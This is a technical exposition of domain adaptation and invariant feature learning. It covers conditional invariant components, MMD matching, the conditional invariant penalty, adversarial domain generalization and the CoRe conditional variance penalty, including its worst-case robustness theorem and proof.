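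Gong and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If P_new(WᵀX) = P_T(WᵀX), then WᵀX is conditionally invariant and P_new(Y) = P_T(Y), provided that two conditions hold:

- W is non-trivial, meaning that the distributions P(WᵀX | Y=c) of the C classes are linearly independent. With two classes, this just means that they differ.
- For all numbers κ_c1 and κ_c2 that are not both zero, the functions κ_c1 P_S(WᵀX | Y=c) + κ_c2 P_T(WᵀX | Y=c), for c = 1, …, C, are linearly independent, leaving out any that are zero.

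The proof for two classes is short. Let q be the true share of class 1 in the target and q′ the share that the method chooses. A perfect match means that

[q′ P_S(·|1) − q P_T(·|1)] + [(1−q′) P_S(·|0) − (1−q) P_T(·|0)] = 0.

Each bracket has the form described in the second condition. That condition prevents nonzero brackets from cancelling, so both must be zero. Summing the first bracket over all feature values gives q′ = q, so P_S(·|1) = P_T(·|1). The same reasoning applies to class 0.

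The second condition fails if a change in one class makes it look like another class. Suppose that pneumonia still affects 0.1% of patients, but another 4.9% have caught a virus that produces no cough, a mild cough and a severe cough in the same 10:30:60 ratio as pneumonia. The overall figures are again 86%, 11% and 3%, so the method fits them perfectly and estimates that 5% of patients have pneumonia. It would also classify everyone with a severe cough as having pneumonia, when only 2% of them do. More unlabelled data of this kind would not correct the error.

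Gong and colleagues argue that such cancellations are common when X causes Y but rare when Y causes X, because in the second case the class distributions have no reason to change in a coordinated way. But the virus example is anticausal, and a change in only one class was enough to produce a cancellation. How rare such cases are depends on the application, and a learner without target labels cannot check for them. Gong and some of the other original authors later described the assumptions as untestable in *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2018). Linear independence has remained a standard requirement. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025), for example, assumes it for the source's class distributions and also assumes that every class occurs in the target.

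### Measuring the mismatch and minimizing it

The method needs a numerical measure of the difference between two distributions, and Gong and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It depends on a kernel k(x, z), a function that scores how similar two points are. If X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Z and Z′ are independent draws from Q, then

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Z, Z′)] − 2 E[k(X, Z)].

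The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions P and Q is large when two points from the same distribution tend to be more alike than two points from different ones. For a feature with two values and a kernel that is 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise, it equals 2(p − q)², where p and q are the probabilities of the first value under P and Q. Gong and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖² / 2σ²), for which the MMD is zero only if P and Q are identical.

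An equivalent definition is the squared distance between the averages of ψ(X) and ψ(Z), where ψ turns each point into a long (usually infinite) list of numbers such that the inner product of ψ(x) and ψ(z) is k(x, z). In this form, the quantity to minimize is

J = ‖ (1/n_S) Σᵢ β(yᵢ) ψ(Wᵀxᵢ) − (1/n_T) Σⱼ ψ(Wᵀxⱼ) ‖².

The first sum runs over the n_S source examples and the second over the n_T target inputs. The weight β(y) = P_new(y) / P_S(y) gives more weight to classes that are more common in the target than in the source. Expanding the square leaves only kernel values, so there is no need to calculate ψ.

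For transferable components, a(yᵢ) ∘ Wᵀxᵢ + b(yᵢ) replaces Wᵀxᵢ in the first sum, where ∘ is componentwise multiplication. A penalty keeps the scales a near 1 and the shifts b near 0, which favours the smaller change when two fit the data. An optional term penalizes components that lose information about the source labels.

The algorithm starts from initial values and repeats these steps:

1. Holding W, a and b fixed, find the class proportions P_new(Y) that minimize the objective. They must be non-negative and add up to 1. This is a quadratic program, a type of problem for which standard software finds the best solution.
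2. Holding the proportions, a and b fixed, improve W by a gradient method that keeps its columns perpendicular and of length 1.
3. For CTC only, hold the proportions and W fixed and improve a and b by a gradient method.

The last stage trains an ordinary classifier on the transformed source examples, weighted by β, and applies it to WᵀX in the target. The objective can have several local minima in W, so the algorithm may stop at one that is not global.

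In practice the match is never perfect. Gong and colleagues therefore bound the difference between the reweighted source and the target in the joint distribution of components and label. Let Δ₀ and Δ₁ be the contributions of the two classes to the mismatch, so that J = ‖Δ₀ + Δ₁‖², and let θ be the angle between them. The squared MMD between the joint distributions is at most J if θ is 90° or less, and at most 2J / sin²θ if θ is between 90° and 180°. At 150° the bound is 8J, and at 180°, where the contributions can cancel completely, there is no bound. Since θ depends on the target's class distributions, the learner does not know which case applies. The result also does not bound the target error, because Gong and colleagues' inequality for that error uses the L1 distance, which the MMD does not control in general.

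### The experiments of 2016

Gong and colleagues first simulated data with two classes and ten features. In the target data, they applied random location-scale changes to five features within each class and an affine transformation to two more, and left three unchanged. They varied the share of class 1 in the target from 0.1 to 0.9, keeping it at 0.5 in the source. Marginal matching became less accurate as the share moved away from 0.5, while CIC performed well throughout. When the share was close to 0.5, marginal matching did better, because CIC has to estimate the class proportions and the estimates contain random error. In a second simulation with equal class proportions, CTC outperformed marginal matching when the learner extracted more than four components.

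The object-recognition data contained images in ten categories from Amazon's website, a webcam, a high-resolution camera and Caltech-256. Average accuracy over nine source-target pairs was 44.8% for an ordinary support vector machine, 49.1% for the 2013 location-scale method, 53.9% for marginal matching and 55.9% for CTC. Adding the term for preserving label information did not help, giving an average of 55.5%.

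The task in the third experiment was to locate a device in a hallway from the strength of WiFi signals, which varied between time periods and between devices. The table gives the percentage of predictions within 3 metres of the true location, averaged over ten random selections of the data.

| Source and target | Ordinary regression | Marginal matching | 2013 location-scale method | CTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
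| Time 1 → time 2 | 80.8 | 88.0 | 86.8 | 89.4 |
| Time 1 → time 3 | 76.4 | 84.2 | 90.6 | 94.8 |
| Time 2 → time 3 | 67.1 | 80.6 | 82.7 | 87.9 |
| Two devices, hallway 1 | 60.0 | 77.5 | 84.4 | 87.0 |
| Two devices, hallway 2 | 49.4 | 78.5 | 77.4 | 87.7 |
| Two devices, hallway 3 | 48.4 | 75.1 | 80.6 | 82.0 |

The improvement over ordinary regression is largest for changes of device. This makes sense if devices differ mainly in sensitivity, which a change of scale can represent. Surrogate kernels, which Gong and colleagues describe as state of the art on this dataset, did slightly better than CTC in the first two rows.

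These results are historical and test only part of the theory. Class proportions changed little in the object-recognition data, and Gong and colleagues attribute most of the gains in both real-data experiments to the location-scale transformation. In the reviews ICML published with the paper, one reviewer wanted the change in P(Y) measured on the real datasets, and another asked for image features from modern neural networks. A reviewer also questioned the WiFi comparison because Gong and colleagues had tuned the methods' settings on a small part of the target data, which requires target labels.

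Later work applied the approach to neural networks. *Mapping conditional distributions for domain adaptation under generalized target shift* (2021) allows both P(Y) and the distribution of pretrained features within each class to change. Its method learns a map from each source class to the corresponding target class and estimates the target class proportions. Generalized target shift differs from generalized label shift, a term from *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, which means that the features are conditionally invariant.

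### Matching labelled sources instead

A learner with at least two labelled sources can compare P(φ(X)|Y) between them directly. The conditional invariant penalty (CIP) does this. With unlimited data, as Wu and colleagues formulate it, CIP chooses a feature map φ and a classifier g to

minimize (1/M) Σₘ Rₘ(g∘φ), subject to 𝔇(Pₘ(φ(X)|Y), Pₘ′(φ(X)|Y)) = 0 for all sources m and m′,

where Rₘ is the risk in source m and 𝔇 is a distance between distributions, such as the MMD. With finite data, a penalty replaces the constraint:

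(1/M) Σₘ R̂ₘ(g∘φ) + λ/(LM²) Σ_y Σ_{m≠m′} 𝔇(P̂ₘ(φ(X)|Y=y), P̂ₘ′(φ(X)|Y=y)).

Here L is the number of classes, hats denote estimates from the training data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A small λ lets the features differ between sources if this improves accuracy, while a large λ can remove useful information.

Wu and colleagues trace CIP to the 2016 paper by Gong and colleagues, but the methods use different information. Chen and Bühlmann (2020) point out in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models* that the 2016 method learns from one labelled source under assumptions that are hard to check, whereas CIP's constraint is empty if there is only one source. CIP does not need the linear-independence condition, because the labels show which examples to compare. It instead assumes that features that are conditionally invariant across the sources remain so in the target.

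Chen and Bühlmann study a linear version that requires only the average prediction given the label to be the same in every source. Suppose that X = vY + sₘ + noise, where sₘ is a shift specific to source m and the noise has the same distribution everywhere. A linear prediction βᵀX satisfies the constraint exactly when βᵀ(sₘ − s₁) = 0 for every m. For example, if the sources are cameras that differ in how much brightness they add equally to two pixels, the pixels' coefficients must sum to zero, so the prediction can use only the difference between the pixels. If the target camera brightens just one of them, that difference is no longer invariant, and this problem could not have been detected from the source data.

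Li, Gong and colleagues developed a kernel version for domain generalization. It measures how much each class's average ψ(X) varies between sources. It also compares the sources' overall distributions after weighting all classes equally, which pools the data when individual classes have few examples. The method then solves a standard eigenvalue problem to find the features that most separate the classes relative to these differences and to the spread within classes. On VLCS, a collection of four photo datasets with five shared categories, it had the highest accuracy in 9 of 10 combinations of source and target datasets. In the other, its accuracy was 55.7%, against 57.1% for a nearest-neighbour classifier on the original features.

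Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*, train the features and the classifier together in a neural network. For each class they add a second network, a discriminator, which receives the features of an example from that class and estimates the probability Dₘ that it came from source m. The discriminator's training maximizes

Σₘ Eₘ[log Dₘ(φ(X)) | Y=y],

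while the feature network's training minimizes it. The best possible discriminator sets Dₘ to the density of the features in source m divided by the sum of their densities in all M sources. Substituting this gives −M log M plus M times the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the M distributions, which is zero only if they are identical. With ideal discriminators, the features therefore reach the minimum exactly when their distribution in that class is the same in every source. In practice, both networks learn by gradient steps from limited data, so training may not reach this point.

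A further discriminator compares the sources with all classes weighted equally. Li, Tian and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits rotated by 0°, 30°, 60° or 90°, on VLCS, and on PACS, which contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each angle, dataset or style served once as the target, with the other three as sources. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Data | Pooled training | Marginal matching | Class discriminators only | Full method |
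|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 85.7 | 87.4 | 86.7 | 88.2 |
| VLCS | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.9 | 69.6 |
| PACS | 65.3 | 67.6 | 69.3 | 68.9 |

The full method beat pooled training in all three cases, but its lead over marginal matching was only about one percentage point. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The class discriminators alone did worse than marginal matching on the digits, where each class had only 80 to 160 training examples per angle. New angles outside the range of the sources were much harder than those within it. The full method reached 94.9% at 30° and 95.6% at 60°, but 78.5% at 0° and 84.0% at 90°.

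### Environment labels and guarantees

CIP and both methods from 2018 require a record of which environment each training example came from, because the penalty compares environments. Many image collections have no such record, or mix photos from many cameras under one name. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen use ID variables instead, and Chen and Bühlmann observe that the same idea applies with environments in place of IDs.

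The theory behind these early methods concerns particular targets. The 2013 and 2016 results give conditions under which the unlabelled inputs from one target determine its class distributions. The two 2018 papers show that the joint distribution of features and label is the same in the training and target data if the features are also conditionally invariant in the target and the class proportions agree. Neither line of work bounds the largest risk over a specified set of possible interventions. A classifier trained on images from three cameras therefore has no guarantee for a fourth camera that alters the images more strongly than any of those three.

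## Core features, style features and the conditional variance penalty

The method of Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (preprint 2017, journal version 2021) compares photos of the same person rather than environments. Two photos of the same person wearing the same glasses may differ in lighting, pose or image quality, but not in the features that make the label right. A predictor whose output differs between the two photos must be relying on something other than those features.

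### The causal model

The model has five equations, in which each k is a fixed function and the noise terms ε are independent of one another:

Y := k_Y(D, ε_Y)
ID := k_ID(Y, ε_ID)
C := k_core(Y, ID)
S := k_style(Y, ID, ε_style) + Δ
X := k_X(C, S)

In the first equation, the environment D affects the label Y. For example, people wear sunglasses more often outdoors, so outdoor photos contain a larger share of people with glasses.

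The second equation describes drawing a person from the class, and ID identifies that person. If photographers choose a person first and then note whether that person wears glasses, the arrow runs from ID to Y instead. The method works in both cases.

The core features C depend only on the label and the ID, so they are identical in all photos of one person with glasses. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen make this assumption to simplify their proofs. The more general version requires only the invariance given Y and ID described earlier, so core features can vary at random among such photos.

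The style features S depend on the label, the person, noise that has the same distribution in every environment, and an added intervention Δ whose distribution can differ between environments. Style can therefore strongly predict the label in training. If outdoor photos are brighter and show more people with glasses, brightness predicts glasses although neither causes the other.

The last equation combines core and style features into the image X. The learner observes X, Y and some of the IDs, but not D, C, S or Δ.

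Whether a feature is core or style depends on the task and on which changes are possible. Glasses are a core feature when the task is to detect them, as in one experiment by Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen. In another, the task was to tell men from women, and glasses were a style feature because mostly men wore them in the training photos. In a third, the task was to tell children from adults in drawings of stick figures. Height was the core feature and movement was the style feature, because the children in the training images moved more.

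### IDs in place of environments

The model resembles that of Gong and colleagues, in which the label also influences both conditionally invariant components and components that depend on the environment. The main difference is that Gong and colleagues compare data from a source and a target, whereas Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen treat the environment as hidden and rely on the ID variable. Their training data can come from a single environment, as long as style varies between photos of the same person. They also never compute C or S, but only discourage the predictor from using S.

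IDs are often available where environment labels are not. A hospital may have several scans of one patient, and a speech collection may have several recordings of one speaker. In videos, neighbouring frames usually show the same objects.

Even when environments are known, IDs can provide information that environment labels do not. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) gives an example with two measurements, x₁ = c + α and x₂ = α. The label is 1 if c is at least 0, and α is 1 in the first source environment, 2 in the second and 0 in the target. Among examples with label 1, c is uniform between 1 and 3 in the first source and between 0 and 2 in the second, so x₁ is uniform between 2 and 4 in both. With label 0, x₁ is uniform between −1 and 1 in both. A method that compares the sources class by class would therefore accept x₁ as invariant, and the rule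 "1 if x₁ is at least 1.5" makes no errors in either source. In the target, c is uniform between 0 and 2 for label 1, and the rule classifies only 25% of these examples correctly.

The same method would reject c, because the distribution of c given the class label differs between the sources. Conditioning on the object instead of the class leads to the right feature, because two views of one object have the same c. If one view comes from each source, x₁ differs by 1 between them, while x₁ − x₂, which equals c, does not change.

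In this example, the mix of objects within a class depends on the environment. The equation for ID above does not allow this, since it does not contain D. Mahajan and colleagues extend the model to allow this dependence. They also prove that even unlimited data with known IDs and environments do not uniquely determine the core features, because different choices of C can produce the same data.

For data without IDs, Mahajan and colleagues propose an algorithm that estimates which examples belong together. It starts from random pairs within each class, learns features that bring paired examples closer together, and then forms new pairs from examples with similar features. On images of digits and clothing, its top ten matches overlapped with the true matches by more than 50%. The algorithm assumes that examples from the same class have more similar core features than examples from different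 classes.

### The CoRe estimator

Conditional variance regularization (CoRe) adds a penalty to the average training loss:

minimize (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ · Ĉ(f).

Examples with the same label and the same ID form a group. If there are m groups G₁, …, G_m, the standard version of the penalty is

Ĉ(f) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/|Gⱼ|) Σ_{i∈Gⱼ} (f(xᵢ) − μⱼ)²,

where |Gⱼ| is the number of examples in group j and μⱼ is their average prediction. This is an estimate of E[Var(f(X) | Y, ID)], the expected variance of the prediction given label and ID. For classification, f(x) is the logit, which for two classes is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of class 1.

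Suppose one person wears glasses in two photos, for which the logits are 2 and 1. Their average is 1.5, and each logit is 0.5 away from it, so the variance is 0.25. Another person appears without glasses in two photos, for which the logits are −1 and −3. Their average is −2 and the variance is 1. The penalty is (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625, even though all four predictions are right.

A photo without an ID forms a group of its own, with zero variance. Adding eight such photos to the four above gives ten groups, and the penalty falls to 1.25/10 = 0.125. The predictions for the two people have not changed, but λ must now be five times as large to have the same effect relative to the average loss. Values of λ are therefore hard to compare between datasets. In an experiment with 10,000 handwritten digits and 200 rotated copies, at most 2% of the groups contributed to the penalty. If no group has more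 than one member, the penalty is zero and CoRe is identical to the pooled estimator.

Having few groups also complicates training. Neural networks learn from small batches of examples, here 120 at a time, and a group contributes to the penalty only if its members are in the same batch. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen keep groups together when they shuffle the data, but when groups are rare, many batches contain no groups.

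There are four variants of the penalty, because one can use the variance or the standard deviation, and apply it to the prediction or to the loss. For the four photos above, with the logistic loss, they give the following values:

| | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction (logit) | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Loss | 0.013 | 0.113 |

The loss versions respond less to differences between confident, correct predictions. If two photos with glasses have logits of 10 and 8, the variance of the logit is 1, but both losses are below 0.001 and their variance is almost zero. In a comparison on a small set of face photos, the four variants did not differ significantly in test error. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen mostly use the variance of the logit in their experiments, but their theorem about small shifts concerns the standard deviation of the loss.

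They suggest choosing the largest λ that does not considerably increase the loss on held-out data. If these data come from the same distribution as the training data, they show how much the penalty increases the loss when nothing changes, but not how much it helps when style does change. Choosing λ therefore also requires judging how large future changes will be.

### Variance within and between groups

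The total variance of the predictions has two parts:

Var(f(X)) = E[Var(f(X) | Y, ID)] + Var(E[f(X) | Y, ID]).

The first part is the variance within groups, which CoRe penalizes. The second is the variance between the groups' averages, which a useful classifier needs because its predictions must differ between people with and without glasses. For the four photos with logits 2, 1, −1 and −3, the total variance of 3.6875 is the sum of 0.625 within groups and 3.0625 between them.

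Ridge regularization, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, does not distinguish between within-group and between-group variance. If it halves all the weights of a linear model, every logit is halved and both variances fall to a quarter, so their ratio stays the same. In an experiment with photos of ten people, a stronger ridge penalty reduced both variances but not the ratio of within-group to between-group variance, while a stronger CoRe penalty did reduce that ratio. The ratio matters because CoRe could in principle also lower its penalty just by shrinking all logits, which would not change any predicted class.

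Another alternative is to penalize the variance given Y alone, which requires no IDs. It equals the within-group variance plus the variance between people of the same class, and those people can differ in their core features. The earlier toy example, in which C indicates a visible frame and S low image quality, shows the consequence. Suppose that a frame is visible in all photos of a person or in none, that image quality varies independently from photo to photo, and that the logit is aC + bS plus a constant. With the training probabilities given earlier, the penalties are:

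| Penalty | Value |
|---|---|
| Ridge | a² + b² |
| Total variance | 0.25a² + 0.25b² + 0.24ab |
| Variance given Y | 0.16a² + 0.09b² |
| Variance given Y and ID (CoRe) | 0.09b² |

Only the last penalty does not penalize the weight of the core feature. The penalty on the variance given Y even penalizes the core feature more heavily than the style feature S, because S follows the label more closely in training and so varies less within each class. In the task of classifying men and women, neither this penalty nor one on the total variance improved on the pooled estimator when the link between gender and glasses was reversed from training.

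The coefficient of b² in the CoRe penalty is the variance of S within groups. If every photo with glasses had low quality and every photo without them had high quality, this variance would be zero, and CoRe would not discourage using S. Its guarantees therefore assume that the relevant style features vary within groups.

### Unknown and known style features

When nobody knows which style features will change, CoRe can use several natural photos of the same person. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen first applied it this way to the glasses photos with altered image quality. They grouped photos of the same person wearing glasses and left photos without glasses ungrouped. They did not specify image quality as the problem in the training procedure.

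The disadvantage is that two photos of a person usually differ in more than image quality, and some of the differences may concern useful features. If a person owns two pairs of glasses, for instance, the penalty discourages using frame size as well as image quality.

Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, analyse this problem for linear predictors wᵀz built on fixed features z of the image. If δⱼ is the difference between the features of the two images in pair j, and there are k pairs, a penalty on squared logit differences is

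(λ/k) Σⱼ (wᵀδⱼ)² = λ wᵀΣw, where Σ = (1/k) Σⱼ δⱼδⱼᵀ.

Suppose the average squared difference within pairs is 4 for image quality and 1 for frame size, and the two differences are uncorrelated. If the predictor gives these features weights w₁ and w₂, the penalty is λ(4w₁² + w₂²), so a λ large enough to make w₁ negligible also reduces w₂. Bai and colleagues instead remove the directions in which pairs differ most and train on what remains. Removing one direction here makes the predictor independent of image quality without restricting the weight of frame size. But if frame size varied more within pairs than image quality did, the method would remove the wrong feature.

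Bai and colleagues compared the two approaches on coloured digits and on birds against different backgrounds, combining each approach with eight training objectives. Removing directions gave higher average accuracy in 15 of the 16 cases. They used validation data to choose how many directions to remove, so the method still requires a judgement about which differences matter.

If the style feature is known, one can instead create pairs that differ only in that feature. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen paired photos with lower-quality copies and used the number of the original photo as the ID. This worked better than pairing different photos of the same person. Generative image editors can make more complex changes. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) describes pairs of celebrity photos in which an editing model followed written instructions to change the person's apparent gender. Unlike simple compression,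 such edits may also alter features that the predictor needs.

### Data augmentation and logit pairing

Ordinary data augmentation also adds altered copies with the same label, but it treats them as separate examples. This can fail if the copies have the same bias as the original data. In the glasses experiment, all the added copies were reduced-quality versions of photos of people with glasses, so low quality still predicted glasses. Adding them to the pooled data made no noticeable difference. CoRe used the same copies but penalized any difference between the logits of a photo and its copy.

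In another experiment, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained classifiers to tell elephants from horses, adding greyscale copies of 250 elephant photos. The pooled estimator treated the copies as extra examples of grey elephants, which strengthened the association between grey and elephants. CoRe paired each copy with its original, which showed the same elephant with its slight natural colouring, so the penalty discouraged the use of colour.

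Pairing can also help when the copies are unbiased, because it makes better use of each copy. In the toy example, the logits of a photo and its lower-quality copy differ by exactly b, whatever the label and the core feature are. Ordinary training has to estimate b from the labels, where the effects of C and S are mixed. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) proves for linear regression that penalizing differences between originals and copies is more sample-efficient than training on the pooled augmented data. The penalty also performed better in the paper's experiments on a standard image collection, where both methods used the same model and data.

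For pairs, the standard CoRe penalty is equivalent to one that researchers developed for a different purpose. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, wanted to protect classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to cause an error. They added λ times the squared difference between the logits of an image x and its altered copy x′ to the training loss. The variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference, so

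(f(x) − f(x′))² = 4 · Var(f(x), f(x′)).

For the two pairs of photos above, the squared differences are 1 and 4, and the variances are 0.25 and 1. Each variance is a quarter of the squared difference, so with the same pairs, the two methods differ only by a constant factor in λ.

The images in a CoRe pair differ through natural variation or a fixed kind of alteration, whereas adversarial training searches for the small change that most increases the current network's loss. On ImageNet, a large photo collection, adding logit pairing to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 27.9%. Kannan and colleagues also found that pairing random images, usually from different classes, made classifiers of digits and house numbers more robust. They suspected that this worked by making the logits smaller, so invariance may not fully explain the benefit of adversarial pairs. Heinze-Deml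 and Meinshausen report that later tests of logit pairing had mixed results, and they consider it an open question whether a penalty like CoRe protects against such attacks.

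## The guarantee under arbitrarily strong interventions and unlimited data

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove that CoRe can make a linear classifier robust to style changes of any size, and that ordinary training cannot. Wu and colleagues summarize the conditions as arbitrarily large interventions and infinite data. The proof also requires several other conditions, some of which rarely hold exactly for real photos.

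### The set of distributions

Let F₀ be the distribution of (ID, Y, S) in training. In a new environment the style features take other values S̃, and F is the distribution of (ID, Y, S̃). For each label y and person id, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen measure the change in style by

D_{y,id} = min E[(S − S̃)ᵀ Σ_{y,id}⁻¹ (S − S̃)],

where Σ_{y,id} is the covariance matrix of S in that group under F₀. The minimum is over all ways of pairing values of S with values of S̃, so D_{y,id} is the lowest average cost of turning the old style distribution into the new one (a squared Wasserstein distance). The matrix Σ_{y,id}⁻¹ makes the cost relative to natural variation. If the brightness of a person's photos has a standard deviation of 5, making them all brighter by 10 costs (10/5)² = 4. With a standard deviation of 1 it would cost 100.

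The average over labels and people is D_style(F₀, F) = E[D_{Y,ID}]. The set of distributions and the worst-case loss are then

𝓕_ξ = {F : D_style(F₀, F) ≤ ξ} and L_ξ(θ) = sup_{F ∈ 𝓕_ξ} E_F[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))],

where θ stands for the parameters of the predictor. The theorem concerns the limit L_∞(θ) as ξ → ∞, which puts no bound on the size of the shift. The shift can also differ between classes. For example, a distribution in 𝓕_ξ might darken all photos with glasses and brighten all the others.

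### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem covers two classes, Y ∈ {−1, 1}, and assumes that the q style features affect the p pixels linearly:

X := k_X(C) + WS,

where W is a p × q matrix. The classifier is a logistic regression with logit xᵀθ and loss log(1 + exp(−y xᵀθ)). There are three numbered assumptions:

- **A1.** Given any Y = y and ID = id, S has positive density under F₀ in a ball of some radius ε > 0 around the origin. Photos of one person therefore vary in every style direction.
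- **A2.** W has full rank q, so no style feature has the same effect on the image as a combination of the others.
- **A3.** Let M be the number of different values of (Y, ID) among n independent draws. Then P(M ≤ n − q) → 1 as n → ∞.

n − M is the total number of photos beyond the first in each group, so A3 requires at least q of these "grouped examples". If there are a million equally likely values of (Y, ID), a sample of 20,000 photos contains about 200 grouped examples on average.

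Under these conditions, Theorem 1 has two parts:

- The pooled estimator has L_∞(θ̂_pool) = ∞ with probability 1.
- For CoRe with λ → ∞, L_∞(θ̂_core) → inf_θ L_∞(θ) in probability as n → ∞.

The infimum is over weight vectors θ, so CoRe approaches the best worst-case loss among linear logistic classifiers only. The proof sets the ridge penalty to zero, but Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen note that it extends to ridge penalties that vanish fast enough as n grows.

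### A two-dimensional case

Suppose an image has two coordinates, X = (C, S), so that W = (0, 1)ᵀ and q = 1. Two photos of one object with label 1 are (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.5). Their logits are θ₁ + 0.3θ₂ and θ₁ − 0.5θ₂, which differ by 0.8θ₂ and have a variance of 0.16θ₂². An infinite penalty on this variance forces θ₂ = 0 and leaves θ₁ free. One pair is enough because there is only one style direction.

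Now let θ = (2, 0.1). Both logits are close to 2, both losses are about 0.13, and the variance within the pair is only 0.0016. But a style shift of −100 lowers each logit by 10, to about −8, and raises the loss to about 8. A shift of −1,000 raises it to about 98. With θ₂ = 0, the loss would stay at 0.13. These shifts are enormous. If style has a standard deviation of 0.5 within groups, a shift of 100 has a cost of 40,000.

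### The proof

If Wᵀθ ≠ 0, the logit depends on style, so some style direction v has γ = θᵀWv ≠ 0. Adding tv to the style features changes the logit of every photo by tγ. As t goes to ∞ or −∞, the loss of one class grows without limit, so L_∞(θ) = ∞.

Ordinary training produces such a θ with probability 1. To see why, let θ̂* be the vector with the lowest training loss among those with Wᵀθ = 0. If the pooled estimator also satisfied Wᵀθ = 0, it would be equal to θ̂*, and the slope of the training loss at θ̂* would be zero in every direction. In a direction Wu, that slope is

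−(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ (k_X(Cᵢ) + WSᵢ)ᵀWu, with rᵢ = yᵢ / (1 + exp(yᵢ xᵢᵀθ̂*)).

Neither θ̂* nor rᵢ depends on the style values Sᵢ, because θ̂* ignores style. With the labels and core features held fixed, the slope is therefore a constant plus a sum of the Sᵢ with nonzero weights rᵢ. Since style has a continuous distribution (A1) and WᵀW is invertible (A2), the sum cancels the constant with probability 0.

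This argument holds even if style does not predict the label. The pooled estimator still gives style a small weight by chance, which makes L_∞ infinite.

For CoRe, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen define the invariant parameter space

I = {θ : f_θ(x(Δ)) is constant in Δ ∈ ℝ^q for all x},

where x(Δ) is the image after a style intervention Δ. Membership in I is a form of counterfactual invariance. In the linear model, I = {θ : Wᵀθ = 0}.

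An infinite penalty restricts CoRe to the set Iₙ of weight vectors with zero variance within every training group. Every θ in I belongs to Iₙ, because photos in the same group share their core features and differ only in style. Conversely, if θ is in Iₙ and photos i and i′ belong to the same group, then

0 = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)ᵀθ = (Sᵢ − Sᵢ′)ᵀWᵀθ.

So Wᵀθ is perpendicular to every style difference within a group. If there are at least q grouped examples, these differences span all q style directions with probability 1, again because style has a continuous distribution. Only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so Wᵀθ = 0. Therefore Iₙ = I, and CoRe coincides with θ̂*, with a probability that approaches 1 by A3.

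For θ in I, changing the style has no effect on the loss, so L_∞(θ) is the expected loss under F₀. The average training loss converges to this expected loss uniformly over θ, so the expected loss of θ̂* approaches the lowest expected loss in I. Since L_∞ is infinite outside I, that is also the lowest possible L_∞.

The three assumptions include no condition that ensures the uniform convergence. The proof also relies on the unstated assumption that the training loss has a minimum. Without a ridge penalty, the loss has no minimum if some weight vector separates the classes perfectly, which is usually possible when each image has more pixels than the training set has images.

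### Nonlinear style effects

Many style changes, such as rotation, do not add a fixed pattern to the image. In a simulation by Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, the core feature is a point's distance from the origin and the style feature is its angle. An object at distance 1 might appear at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The differences between these points span the whole plane although there is only one style feature, so a linear classifier with zero variance within the group must have θ = 0. With a nonlinear classifier, which Theorem 1 does not cover, CoRe found a circular boundary and had a test error of about 0%, compared with 58% for the pooled estimator.

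A nonlinear classifier can also have zero penalty without being invariant. Suppose style, x₂, lies between −1 and 1 in all training photos, and the logit is 2x₁ + g(x₂), where g is 0 between −1 and 1 and has a slope of 0.1 outside that range. The variance within every group is zero, but a style shift of 100 changes the logit by about 10. A linear function cannot behave this way, because if it is constant on an interval, it is constant everywhere.

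*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves a related result for IRM. It constructs a nonlinear predictor that matches the best invariant predictor on almost all training data but, if the test environment is far enough from the training environments, matches an ordinarily trained predictor on almost all test data. This difficulty is general. In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) show for regression that generalizing to interventions that move the inputs outside the range of the training data requires strong assumptions about the function there, such as that it continues linearly. Theorem 1 relies on such an assumption, that the logit is linear.

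### Core features that vary within groups

The proof assumes that photos in the same group have exactly the same core features. Suppose the pair in the two-dimensional case were instead (1, 0.3) and (1.2, −0.5). Zero variance would then require θ₂ = 0.25θ₁, so any predictor other than θ = 0 would depend on style. If photos of another object are (−1, 0.1) and (−0.9, 0.6), zero variance also requires θ₂ = −0.2θ₁. Only θ = 0 satisfies both conditions, which gives every photo a probability of 50%, and collecting more groups cannot change this. Camera noise, which changes every pixel slightly, would have the same effect on real photos.

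A finite penalty avoids this collapse but loses the guarantee. Even if core features are fixed within groups, the variance penalty has zero gradient at any θ with Wᵀθ = 0, so the argument for the pooled estimator applies unchanged. CoRe with the variance penalty and any finite λ therefore has infinite L_∞ with probability 1.

With the standard-deviation version of the penalty, a large enough finite λ can produce the predictor that the theorem describes. Suppose the only group is the original pair, (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.5), and the training loss has a slope of −0.2 in θ₂ at θ₂ = 0. The variance penalty, 0.16λθ₂², leaves θ₂ nonzero at every finite λ, though no larger than 0.625/λ. The standard-deviation penalty, 0.4λ|θ₂|, has a kink at zero and makes θ₂ exactly zero once λ reaches 0.5.

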